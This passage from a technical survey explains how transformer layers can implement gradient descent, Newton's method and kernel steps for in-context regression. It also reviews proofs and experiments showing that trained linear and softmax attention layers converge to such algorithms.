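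Before fitting anything, the network can also use one attention layer with six heads to check whether every label in the prompt is 0 or 1. If so, later layers give the logistic regression prediction. If the labels vary continuously, they usually give the least squares prediction.

Bai and colleagues also trained 12-layer transformers on mixtures of tasks. One model came close to the right ridge regression at each of two noise levels, and another came close to least squares on regression prompts and logistic regression on classification prompts. Models trained on only one of the tasks did worse on the other. These results show that the network adapts to the prompt, but not that it holds out examples for validation. The best predictor for mixed noise is a blend of ridge regressions whose proportions depend on the examples, and a network that approximated this blend directly would make much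 the same predictions as one that held examples out.

### Newton's method for the inverse

Constructions based on plain GD need many layers when $\kappa$ is large. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, avoided this by fitting Newton's method for matrix inversion into attention layers. The method starts from a rough guess $M_0$ at the inverse of $S = X^\top X$ and repeats

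$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y.$$

Rearranging the update gives

$$I - M_{k+1}S = (I - M_k S)^2,$$

so each iteration squares the remaining error, while GD multiplies it by a fixed factor.

The earlier prompt with examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and query 3 has $S = 5$ and $X^\top y = 10$. The true value is 6. Starting from $M_0 = 0.1$, Newton's method gives successive predictions of 3, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98. GD with the earlier learning rate gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63.

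The advantage is much larger on badly scaled data. Suppose $S$ has eigenvalues 100 and 1. With a step size suited to the larger eigenvalue, GD removes 1% of the error along the other eigenvector at each step, so reducing that error a thousandfold takes 688 steps. Newton's method takes 17 iterations from $M_0 = S/10{,}000$. In general, GD needs on the order of $\kappa \log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps and Newton's method on the order of $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In experiments by Fu and colleagues on 20-dimensional inputs with a condition number of 100, GD needed about 2,000 steps where 21 Newton iterations were enough.

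The matrix $M_k$ has $d^2$ entries, which could make it expensive to store. Fu and colleagues store only its product with each example, so the main part of token $j$ is $x_j$ and $M_k x_j$. To update token $t$, an attention layer uses $x_t$ as the query vector and $M_k x_j$ as both the keys and the values. Since $M_k$ is symmetric, the result is

$$\sum_j M_k x_j\,\big((M_k x_j)^\top x_t\big) = M_k S M_k x_t.$$

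The layer subtracts half of this from $M_k x_t$, and the MLP doubles the result, which gives $M_{k+1}x_t$. The attention uses ReLUs here too, so a second head handles negative scores. The hidden size grows in proportion to $d$, compared with $d^2$ for Akyürek and colleagues' ridge regression program.

The speed comes from reusing earlier results. Both the attention scores and the values already contain $M_k$, so each layer roughly doubles the highest power of $S$, whereas a GD layer raises it by only one.

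The network needs $k + 8$ layers for $k$ iterations, because three layers prepare $M_0$ and five turn $M_k$ into a prediction. A 12-layer transformer can therefore run only four iterations. Fu and colleagues' trained 12-layer models progressed by roughly three iterations per middle layer, compared with one in this construction, so they were not following it exactly. The proof also uses attention without a causal mask, whereas the trained models used one.

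### Softmax attention as a gradient step on functions

When an MLP comes before linear attention, the MLP's features determine the kernel. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, showed that the attention scores can supply the kernel themselves. The network then performs gradient descent in function space, which updates a function $f$ directly instead of a weight vector. Starting from $f_0 = 0$, each layer computes

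$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + r\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f_\ell(x_i)\big)\,k(x_i, x),$$

where $k$ is the kernel and $r$ the step size. Each example pushes the function up or down in proportion to the current error there, and the kernel determines how far the push spreads. As in the linear construction, the label slots hold the remaining errors. Setting $k(x, x') = x^\top x'$ recovers ordinary GD on a linear model.

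The best kernel depends on the task. Cheng and colleagues considered labels drawn from a Gaussian process, a random function whose smoothness is set by a kernel. If the attention scores compute that kernel, the network's prediction approaches the best possible one as layers are added. In their experiments, the most accurate networks were those whose attention matched the kernel used to generate the labels.

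Softmax does not quite fit this description, because a kernel's value depends only on the two inputs being compared, while a softmax weight also depends on the other examples through the sum in its denominator. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, worked out what the denominator does in a single layer. The table gives the layer's output for the query $x_q$, and its first two rows describe one GD step from zero.

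| Attention | Output for the query | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\dfrac{\eta}{n}\displaystyle\sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top x_q$ | Learning rate $\eta$ |
| Kernel | $\dfrac{\eta}{n}\displaystyle\sum_i y_i\, k(x_i, x_q)$ | $\eta$ and any settings of the kernel |
| Softmax | $c\,\displaystyle\sum_i y_i\,\frac{e^{x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top x_q/\sigma^2}}$ | Scale $c$ and kernel width $\sigma$ |

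Dragutinović and colleagues studied classification, where $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 in the position of the correct class and a final softmax turns the output into probabilities. The same formulas apply to regression if $y_i$ is a number.

They assume that every input has length one. The squared distance between two inputs is then $2 - 2x^\top x'$, so

$$e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2} = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\, e^{x^\top x'/\sigma^2}.$$

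The left side is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart. Up to a constant, it equals the numerator of the softmax weight. The denominator therefore acts as a learning rate that depends on the prompt:

$$\eta(X) = \frac{c}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(x_i, x_q)}.$$

The rate is low when many examples lie near the query and high when few do. It can also differ between two queries with the same examples, so a softmax layer does not take one ordinary GD step and apply the resulting function to every query. With $c = 1$, its output is a weighted average of the labels, which statisticians have known since the 1960s as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. The formula can validly be read as either a gradient step or a local average.

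The kernel width $\sigma$ determines how strongly softmax attention favours examples close to the query. Linear attention scores an example identical to the query only 1.15 times as high as one 30 degrees away. For softmax attention, the ratio is 1.14 when $\sigma^2 = 1$ but 3.8 when $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. Training can narrow the kernel by enlarging the query and key weights.

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the effects of kernel width and learning rate separately on a task with five classes, each covering part of a sphere. A softmax layer with its width fixed at $\sigma^2 = 1$ gained little from its adaptive learning rate. Kernel GD with a tuned width and a constant learning rate was about as accurate as the full softmax layer, but had a higher loss because its predictions were less confident. The width therefore accounted for most of the accuracy, and the adaptive rate allowed more confidence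 on easy prompts.

In the same work, trained layers closely matched the formulas. Linear attention resembled one GD step, and softmax attention resembled one adaptive kernel step. Most softmax models learned to attend to similar examples and copy their labels, but some attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels. The results cover one layer without an MLP, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open question.

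Softmax and linear attention also respond differently when the inputs change scale. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, a softmax layer with $c = \sigma = 1$ predicts 3.9 instead of 6, because a weighted average of 2 and 4 cannot exceed 4. If all the inputs double and the function stays the same, the correct answer is 12. The softmax layer then predicts 8, while a linear layer with $\eta = 0.4$ predicts 48, like the single GD step in the earlier example. These inputs don't have length one, so the RBF interpretation does not apply. Since the softmax prediction is too low and the linear prediction is too high, a surrogate model with linear attention may mispredict how a softmax network fails.

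### Training a deep network inside the prompt

*In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2025) extended these constructions to GD on a network with $N$ layers. For each GD step, its ReLU-attention transformer reproduces backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradients. It computes each layer's output, works backwards through the derivatives, and then updates the weights. This takes $2N + 4$ transformer layers per step, or $(2N+4)L$ for $L$ steps.

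A second construction uses softmax attention and needs only $4L$ layers for $L$ GD steps, whatever the depth of the inner network. It relies on a universal approximation result that softmax attention can approximate a broad class of functions. For 100 steps on a six-layer network, the ReLU version has 1,600 layers and the softmax version has 400.

The ReLU version also needs very wide tokens, because each token holds every weight of the inner network. A six-layer inner network with 20 inputs, 20 outputs and 50 units in each hidden layer has 12,000 weights.

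Wu and colleagues' trained transformers performed as well as networks trained directly on the examples in experiments where three-, four- and six-layer networks generated the data. They mention as a minor limitation that trained transformers do not always achieve the theoretical construction, but this is more serious for anyone who wants to explain the trained models.

### Solving the problem without iteration

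For a straight line $y = a + bx$, the least squares solution has a simple formula. If $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the examples, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the labels, the prediction for a query $u$ is

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y} + \frac{C}{V}(u - \bar{x}).$$

Attention can compute the averages and products, but the formula also requires dividing $C$ by $V$. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) uses layer normalisation for the division, an idea taken from Akyürek and colleagues. The first of two linear-attention layers subtracts the averages from the examples. The second produces a vector with large entries $V$ and $-V$ and much smaller entries proportional to $C/\sqrt{2}$. The standard deviation of this vector is almost exactly $V/\sqrt{2}$, so when layer normalisation divides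 by it, $C/\sqrt{2}$ becomes $C/V$.

*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* gave an earlier version of this construction, which needed long prompts because its averages included the query and the query's placeholder label of zero. The newer construction masks out both.

To test whether training produces this division, Hagiwara trained ten small two-layer networks to output the least squares prediction, with a penalty that favoured sparse output weights. In two runs, including the most accurate, the reciprocal of the standard deviation used by layer normalisation had a correlation above 0.9 with $1/V$, as the construction requires. However, two runs with correlations below 0.5 were more accurate than the other high-correlation run, so the networks probably had more than one way to solve the task. In the earlier experiment, the most accurate run had a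 correlation of only 0.51.

Hagiwara also compared the best run with GD. The run's average squared error was 0.000058, and four GD steps with a well-chosen learning rate reached 0.000061, so error alone could hardly distinguish the exact formula from four GD steps. The number of layers distinguishes them better, because two layers can perform only two steps at one step per layer.

### What a list of possible algorithms can establish

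Constructions can refute claims that a transformer could not run some algorithm, for instance because it has no room for a matrix inverse or cannot divide. They also give researchers more quantities to look for inside a trained network, such as the products of each input with an approximate inverse in Fu and colleagues' construction.

Convergence rates can rule out some explanations. If a 12-layer network solves a problem that takes plain gradient descent (GD) 2,000 steps, the network is not taking one plain GD step per layer.

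The layer counts of the constructions are upper bounds on the number of layers needed, so they cannot rule out an algorithm in the same way. Another design may need far fewer layers. For example, Fu and colleagues use one layer for a Newton iteration that took 13 in an earlier construction.

Bai and colleagues also prove that a transformer of limited size that achieves the lowest possible loss on enough training prompts will predict nearly as well as their constructions on new prompts from the same distribution. The proof assumes that training finds this minimum. It bounds the network's error but doesn't identify its algorithm, since a network that ran Newton's method and one that ran GD for long enough could both satisfy the bound.

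## Does training a one-layer simplified transformer lead to gradient descent?

Training a single layer of linear attention on linear regression leads to gradient descent, provided the functions have no common slope and training starts from suitable weights. Von Oswald and colleagues first saw this in an experiment. Three groups then proved in 2023 that one step of gradient descent is the best prediction rule such a layer can implement, and one of them also proved that training can reach it. Other tasks and other kinds of attention can lead to different algorithms.

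### The one-layer experiment

Von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on prompts with 10 examples. Each input had 10 coordinates, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the weights of the function that generated the labels followed a standard normal distribution. The labels contained no noise, and the loss measured only the error in the prediction for the query. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with 2,048 new tasks at each training step.

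The baseline was their own construction, which takes exactly one gradient descent step from zero. Its only free parameter is the learning rate, which they tuned on 10,000 tasks. Without tuning, a mismatch with the trained transformer could have been due simply to a bad rate.

They then compared the two models' predictions and sensitivities on 10,000 validation tasks. The sensitivities measure how much the prediction changes when each coordinate of the query changes. Both models are linear in the query, so each model's sensitivities are the weight vector it infers from the prompt. If these vectors match, the models make the same prediction for every query with that prompt.

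The trained layer and the GD step had identical losses, and their predictions and inferred weight vectors agreed almost perfectly across five random seeds. The matching loss shows that the layer isn't running OLS. Ten noise-free examples determine ten coefficients, so OLS would make no error, while the best single GD step on these distributions still leaves about half the error of always predicting zero.

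After correcting for scale, von Oswald and colleagues found that the trained $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $PW_V$ also matched the construction closely enough to see by eye. When they averaged the trained and constructed weights, the resulting layer had the same loss as the other two. The equal loss is stronger evidence than agreement in outputs, because averaging the weights of two networks that solve a task in different ways usually gives a worse network.

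### Why one step is the best the layer can do

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that every linear attention layer with the lowest possible population loss computes one step of gradient descent. The proof assumes that the inputs and the target function's weights follow standard normal distributions, and it allows noise in the labels.

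The proof starts by rewriting the loss. For a given prompt, the layer's prediction is $v^\top x_q$, where $x_q$ is the query input and $v$ is a weight vector that depends on the examples. Mahankali and colleagues show that the loss equals

$$C + \mathbb{E}\,\|v - \hat w\|^2,$$

where $\hat w$ is the ridge regression solution for the prompt and $C$ is a constant. Training therefore pulls the layer towards ridge regression. The layer cannot get there, because ridge regression requires a matrix inverse and the layer can only add and multiply.

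What the layer can do is combine three sums over the examples: $\sum_i y_i x_i$, $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ and $\sum_i y_i^2$. Two symmetries of the data show which combination is best:

- If every label changes sign, so does $\hat w$. The sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ also changes sign, but the other two stay the same. Prompts with flipped labels are equally likely, so any contribution from the other two sums only adds error.
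- No direction in the input space is special, so the layer should treat all directions alike. It should therefore multiply $\sum_i y_i x_i$ by a single number.

The best choice is then $v = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, which is one GD step from zero. For $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions with noise variance $\sigma^2$, Mahankali and colleagues' formula for the best rate works out as

$$\eta = \frac{1}{N + d + 1 + \sigma^2}.$$

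This rate is low because the inputs in a short prompt may not represent the input distribution accurately. Without noise, the error after the step is $(d+1)/(N+d+1)$ times the error of always answering zero. For the standard task with $d=20$ dimensions and $N=40$ examples, that ratio is 0.34. Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer had an error of 0.0006 on the same scale, far lower than the best single layer of linear attention can achieve.

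Mahankali and colleagues also showed that if the training labels come from a neural network of any depth with random weights, the best layer still takes one GD step on a *linear* regression loss. The result therefore depends a lot on the architecture. A layer this simple can use the examples in very few ways, and a GD step is the best of them even when the task isn't linear.

### Inputs that vary more in some directions

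A plain GD step works badly when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Let $\Lambda$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs and $w$ the true weight vector. With many examples, the average of $y_i x_i$ approaches $\Lambda w$. If two uncorrelated inputs have variances 9 and 1, the step overstates the first coefficient ninefold relative to the second, and no single learning rate can correct both.

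The layer can correct this through its key and query matrices. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proved that for normally distributed inputs with any covariance, a layer achieves the lowest possible loss by taking one step of preconditioned gradient descent. This method multiplies the step by a fixed matrix, which scales each direction differently.

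Zhang and colleagues found the same solution independently and give the trained layer's prediction as

$$\hat y = g^\top \Gamma^{-1} x_q, \qquad g = \frac{y_1x_1 + \dots + y_Mx_M}{M}, \qquad \Gamma = \left(1+\frac1N\right)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N}\, I.$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples in each training prompt and $M$ is the number in the current prompt. The trace $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda$ is the sum of the input variances, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The vector $g$ is the result of one GD step from zero with a learning rate of 1, and $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the preconditioner.

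If $N$ is very large, $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$, so the preconditioner cancels the distortion and the layer recovers $w$. With shorter training prompts, the last term of $\Gamma$ shrinks the estimate. For variances of 9 and 1 and $N = 10$, the diagonal entries of $\Gamma$ are 10.9 and 2.1, so on average the layer recovers 83% of the first coefficient (9/10.9) and 48% of the second (1/2.1). With $N = 1{,}000$ it recovers 99.8% and 98.9%. Ahn and colleagues compare this term to a regulariser. Like the penalty in ridge regression, it shrinks the estimate most in the directions where the inputs vary least.

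The matrix $\Gamma$ depends only on the training distribution, so the trained layer applies the same $\Gamma^{-1}$ to every prompt, whereas OLS computes a new inverse from each prompt's inputs.

### Why training finds this solution

Zhang and colleagues proved that training reaches the optimum, at least for gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. A proof of optimality alone does not guarantee this, because the loss is not convex and gradient descent could in principle get stuck.

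They first reduce the problem to two quantities. From their chosen starting weights, most entries of the weight matrices either have no effect on the prediction or stay at zero throughout training. What remains is a number $u$ from $PW_V$ and a $d \times d$ matrix $U$ from $W_K^\top W_Q$. Up to a constant, the loss is

$$\ell(U,u) = \operatorname{tr}\left[\tfrac12 u^2\, \Gamma\Lambda U\Lambda U^\top - u\,\Lambda^2U^\top\right],$$

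and it is lowest exactly when $uU = \Gamma^{-1}$.

The one-dimensional case with $\Lambda = 1$ shows the difficulty. The loss becomes $\frac12\Gamma u^2U^2 - uU$, with $\Gamma = 1 + 2/N$. Any pair with $uU = 1/\Gamma$ is optimal, including pairs in which both numbers are negative. The point $u = U = 0$ lies halfway between a positive solution and its negative. It is a saddle point, where the loss is higher but the slope is zero, so training that starts there never moves.

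Gradient flow also converges to the saddle from some other starting points. If $u$ and $U$ begin with equal sizes and opposite signs, both shrink towards zero. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with a specific initialization, which in one dimension amounts to $u = U = \sigma$ for a small positive $\sigma$. The initial loss is then $\frac12\Gamma\sigma^4 - \sigma^2$, which is negative if $\sigma^2\Gamma < 2$. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so it cannot reach the saddle, where the loss is zero.

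In $d$ dimensions, $U$ starts as $\sigma$ times a random matrix of the form $\Theta\Theta^\top$ with Frobenius norm 1. The condition becomes $\sigma^2\sqrt d\,\|\Gamma\| < 2$, where $\|\Gamma\|$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$. At the start, $|u|$ equals the Frobenius norm of $U$, and gradient flow keeps the two equal throughout training.

The last step is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which states that for some positive constant $\mu$,

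$$\|\nabla \ell\|^2 \ge \mu\,(\ell - \ell_{\min})$$

everywhere along the path. The slope can therefore vanish only where the loss is at its minimum. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to $\|\nabla\ell\|^2$, so the gap to the minimum shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$.

The saddle probably also explains why, with some random seeds, von Oswald and colleagues' training loss barely moved for a long time and then dropped suddenly to the level of GD. They initialised the weights very close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and without the special form that Zhang and colleagues require. A run that starts with mismatched signs would first drift towards the saddle and then take a while to leave. Adding a second attention head made training fast and reliable.

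### What the proofs assume

The experiment and the three proofs use slightly different settings.

| Work | Inputs | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Oswald and colleagues | Uniform, independent coordinates | Exact | Training with Adam gives one GD step (experiment) |
| Mahankali and colleagues | Standard normal | Noisy | Every optimal layer takes one GD step |
| Ahn and colleagues | Normal, any covariance | Exact | One preconditioned GD step is optimal |
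| Zhang and colleagues | Normal, any covariance | Exact | Gradient flow reaches one preconditioned GD step |

The normal distribution matters mainly for the exact formulas. The general solution is the same for von Oswald and colleagues' uniform inputs, although the best gradient descent step recovers on average 51% of each coefficient, compared with 48% for normal inputs.

All the proofs use the population loss, which amounts to training on infinitely many tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues tested repeated training on a fixed set of 128, 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tasks. The trained layer failed to match GD with very few tasks, but the match was almost perfect with more than 2,048. This is a small number for a layer that has to work on functions it has never seen, so the assumption of infinite data seems fairly harmless here.

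Merging the weight matrices is a more serious simplification. Zhang and colleagues train $W_K^\top W_Q$ as one matrix and $PW_V$ as another, whereas a real transformer trains all four separately. Both versions can represent the same functions, so the optimality results still hold, but the convergence proof does not apply to separate matrices because gradient descent follows a different path when it adjusts the factors of a product. Zhang and colleagues also do not establish what happens with ordinary random starting weights, finite step sizes and random batches of tasks. The experiment used separate matrices, ordinary random weights and Adam, which suggests that training usually succeeds under these conditions.

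### Functions that share a common part

So far the functions' weights have averaged zero. In practice, tasks often have something in common. For example, house prices rise with floor area in every city, but by different amounts. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, studied functions whose weights vary around a non-zero mean $\beta^*$.

It would be sensible to start the GD step from $\beta^*$ instead of zero. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction can do this only if the query token's label slot starts at $-\beta^{*\top}x_q$, but the standard prompt puts a zero there. Linear attention adds only terms that involve a sum over the examples to the slot, so the layer cannot add a fixed function of the query alone.

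Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that this causes an unavoidable error. For $M$ examples, inputs with independent coordinates of variance 1 and noise-free labels, the loss of the best attention layer exceeds that of the best layer with an MLP by at least

$$\frac{2}{3(M+1)}\,\|\beta^*\|^2.$$

Suppose there are 20 dimensions and 40 examples, every entry of $\beta^*$ is 10, and the weights vary around this mean with variance 1. The bound is then about 32.5. Adding an MLP brings the best possible loss down to 6.9, however large $\beta^*$ is.

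The MLP in question is linear, meaning that it only multiplies each token by two matrices. That is enough to copy $\beta^\top x_q$ into the prediction for some trained vector $\beta$. The optimal layer with an MLP then predicts

$$\hat y = \left(\beta - A\,\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M(\beta^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i\right)^{\!\top} x_q,$$

which is one preconditioned GD step from $\beta$, with $A$ as the preconditioner. The best $\beta$ is $\beta^*$ itself. The claim that the layer runs GD therefore survives, but the starting point becomes something the network has to learn in training. The title of a workshop paper, *The initialization determines whether in-context learning is gradient descent* (2025), puts the same emphasis on the starting point.

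Zhang, Wu and Bartlett also trained GPT-2-style models with six layers, with and without MLPs, on noise-free functions in 20 dimensions.

| Mean of the function's weights | Loss with MLPs | Loss without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in every coordinate | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| 10 in every coordinate | 0.013 | 8.871 |

Removing the MLPs made little absolute difference when the mean was zero but a very large difference when it was nonzero. A surrogate model without MLPs would therefore poorly predict how a standard transformer behaves on tasks with a shared component, even though it looks adequate on the usual benchmark.

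The training result is weaker in this setting. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that gradient flow finds the best $\beta$ and $A$ when it adjusts them directly, but they do not prove this for gradient flow on the attention and MLP weights.

### Sequences whose tokens depend on one another

The examples in a regression prompt are independent, so their order carries no information, whereas words in a sentence depend on the words before them. *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers* (Vladarean, Zhang and Sra, 2026) comes slightly closer to language by using sequences from a linear dynamical system. A hidden state evolves by $s_{t+1} = As_t + \text{noise}$, and the network receives only one noisy number per step, $y_t = c^\top s_t + \text{noise}$. The matrix $A$ and the vector $c$ change from one sequence to the next.

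Each token contains two consecutive observations, so $y_t$ serves as the input and $y_{t+1}$ as the label. Vladarean and colleagues prove that a linear attention layer that predicts the last observation with the lowest possible loss can do so with one GD step on

$$\frac{1}{2(T-2)}\sum_{t=1}^{T-2}(y_{t+1} - w\,y_t)^2,$$

where $T$ is the length of the sequence. The proof requires $A$ and $-A$ to be equally likely, much as the regression results require the function's weights to average zero.

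The result covers only the case where the layer predicts each observation from a single earlier one, so that $w$ is a single number. If the layer uses two or more earlier observations, the optimal weights are unknown. In experiments, Vladarean and colleagues found that trained layers of this kind had a regular pattern of zeros in their weights, and they connect this pattern to a generalised form of the preconditioned conjugate gradient method, a faster relative of GD. They do not prove that training converges, even for a single earlier observation.

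Language models add a complication because they use a causal mask and their training loss includes the prediction at every position. In a single layer, the mask does not affect the final prediction, because the last token can attend to everything before it. The mask matters when the loss includes earlier positions, because the same weights then have to work for prompts of every length. In the isotropic regression task without noise, the best learning rate per example after $m$ examples is $1/(m+d+1)$. In 10 dimensions, this is 1/12 after one example and 1/21 after ten, so a layer with one fixed rate cannot be optimal for every prompt length.

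According to Vladarean and colleagues' review of earlier work, researchers have convergence results for this kind of training only for restricted sequences. Sander and colleagues (2024) studied noise-free sequences $y_{t+1} = Ay_t$, with $A$ drawn from a family of commuting, rotation-like matrices, and found that the optimal layer takes a gradient descent step at every position. Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed that gradient flow reaches this solution if the weight matrices start out diagonal and the first token follows a suitable distribution.

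### Softmax attention

Restoring the softmax worsens the match with ordinary GD. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not reach the loss of one GD step on their regression task, even after they tuned the training settings.

They explain this with an approximation. For small scores $s_i$, the exponential $e^{s_i}$ is close to $1 + s_i$. The $s_i$ part is what a GD step needs. The 1 gives every example some weight whatever the query is, which adds a multiple of the average label to the prediction. A second head can remove this offset by using scores of the opposite sign and subtracting its output:

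$$(1+s_i) - (1-s_i) = 2s_i.$$

Von Oswald and colleagues found a cancellation of this kind in the weights of a trained two-head layer. Each head's key-query matrix had unwanted off-diagonal entries, which almost vanished when the heads were combined. The second head reduced the loss considerably and brought the layer's predictions much closer to those of GD, but linear attention did better on both measures. Layer normalisation made both worse.

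Convergence is harder to prove with softmax because the loss is no longer a polynomial in the weights. Zhang and Cao (2026) note in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* that Huang and colleagues extended the regression result to one softmax layer in 2024, but only under a strong assumption about how training proceeds.

### A layer that learns a different algorithm from its teacher

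Zhang and Cao obtained a full convergence proof for softmax attention on a classification task. The labels are $+1$ or $-1$, according to which side of a plane each input lies on. The prompt contains the products $z_i = y_ix_i$, and its last token contains a current guess $\theta$ at the direction of the plane. The layer has to output an improved guess instead of a label. A common loss for this problem, closely related to logistic regression, is

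$$L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\theta^\top z_i}.$$

Dividing its negative gradient by the loss itself gives

$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta^\top z_j}}\; z_i.$$

The right-hand side is softmax attention with scores $-\theta^\top z_i$ and values $z_i$. One softmax head can therefore compute an exact step of normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by the current loss. By contrast, Bai and colleagues' construction for logistic regression needs many ReLU heads to approximate a step of ordinary gradient descent.

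To see whether training finds this solution, Zhang and Cao trained the layer to imitate a teacher that takes one step of *ordinary* GD with learning rate $\alpha$. The inputs are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, and the starting guess is a random vector of length 1. All the layer's weights start at zero. For linear attention that would be the saddle point, but softmax attention with zero scores still averages the tokens, so the gradient is not zero.

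Zhang and Cao prove that the weight matrices keep a simple form throughout training, with only two numbers that change, one scaling the values and the other scaling the scores. If the prompts are long enough, with $n$ at least of order $d^2$, these numbers converge to within about $1/d$ of $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and 1. With those values, the layer takes a step of normalised GD with a learning rate of about $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which is a different algorithm from the teacher's.

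Zhang and Cao take this as a sign that transformers may discover their own algorithms instead of just imitating. Another, more mundane explanation is that the layer cannot remove the softmax denominator, so it could not have implemented ordinary GD. The training data also do little to push it towards different behaviour, because in high dimensions a random guess of length 1 has nearly the same loss on every long prompt, about $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. The learned rate contains this factor because multiplying by it almost cancels the division by the loss.

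The two algorithms take different steps when the guess has a length other than 1. With $\sigma = 1$, the expected loss is about 1.65 for a guess of length 1, and about 90 for a guess of length 3 that is roughly perpendicular to the true direction. In the second case, the teacher's step would be about 55 times as long as the trained layer's.

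## What do deeper, looped and step-by-step models learn?

Trained networks with $L > 1$ layers of linear attention usually beat $L$ steps of plain gradient descent. The layers can carry out those $L$ steps, but training can also give each layer its own learning rate or have one layer prepare the data for the next. Layers may also do other work, such as joining each input to its label by copying.

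### Two looped layers and five separate ones

Von Oswald and colleagues trained two deeper models on their ten-dimensional regression task. One was a looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, in this case twice. The other had five layers with separate weights. Early in training, both models' predictions resembled those of plain GD. By the end, both had a lower loss than GD run for the same number of steps with tuned learning rates.

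A variant that they call GD++ closed the gap. Each GD++ step updates the labels as before, but it also changes every input, including the query:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\,x_j, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top.$$

(They write $S$ as $XX^\top$, with the inputs in columns.) One attention head can make both changes, because its value matrix can pass on the input along with the error.

The looped model matched GD++ almost perfectly with a single learning rate $\eta$ and a single $\gamma$, and averaging its trained weights with the constructed ones left the loss unchanged. The five-layer model needed a separate $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for each layer. Its predictions then agreed closely with GD++, but averaging the weights raised the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that their correction for scale was too simple for separate layers. For now, the evidence for the five-layer model is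 only that its outputs match those of GD++, which is weaker than the evidence for the looped model.

A twelve-layer model with MLPs and four linear attention heads per layer showed a similar resemblance. A model with ten looped layers did worse than the one with five separate layers, so choosing a different step for each layer helped more than doubling the number of steps.

### How GD++ evens out the curvature

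The eigenvalues of $S$ measure how steeply the loss curves in each direction, and GD is slow when they differ widely. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, GD++ multiplies every input by $1-\gamma\lambda$. The eigenvalue is a sum of squared inputs, so it becomes

$$\lambda' = \lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2.$$

Suppose the eigenvalues are 10 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.05$. The new eigenvalues are $10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5$ and $1 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.90$, so their ratio falls from 10 to 2.8. The examples still determine the right answer, because the query changes in the same way.

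We can follow the remaining error through two steps that share a learning rate, here applied to the sum over examples. Plain GD does best with a rate of $2/11$, which leaves 67% of the error in each direction. GD++ can use a rate of 0.4:

| Direction | Error factor in step 1 | Error factor in step 2 | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | $1 - 0.4 \times 10 = -3$ | $1 - 0.4 \times 2.5 = 0$ | 0% |
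| Shallow | $1 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.6$ | $1 - 0.4 \times 0.90 = 0.64$ | 38% |

The first step increases the error in the steep direction, and the second corrects it. Each layer computes its step from the inputs it receives, so the transformation only helps later layers and is of no use in a one-layer model.

A large $\gamma$ can erase a direction from the inputs, so that later layers can't correct errors along it. In this example, $\gamma = 0.1$ would erase the steep direction. The values of $\gamma$ that von Oswald and colleagues extracted from trained looped models fell from 0.179 for prompts with 10 examples to 0.029 for prompts with 100. In each case $1/\gamma$ was above the largest eigenvalue they observed, so the transformation never erased a direction.

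In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues proved that GD++ with well-chosen settings converges at the same rate as Newton's method, taking on the order of $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. The formula for $\lambda'$ helps explain this speed. Its graph is flat at $\lambda = 1/(3\gamma)$, so eigenvalues within 10% of that point end up within 1% of one another. The layers need different values of $\gamma$ to repeat this effect, because each transformation also shrinks the eigenvalues.

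### What theory establishes for several separate layers

Ahn and colleagues studied $L$ layers whose weights they restricted so that each layer has one free matrix $A_\ell$ and leaves the inputs alone. Each layer then computes

$$w \leftarrow w - A_\ell \nabla L(w),$$

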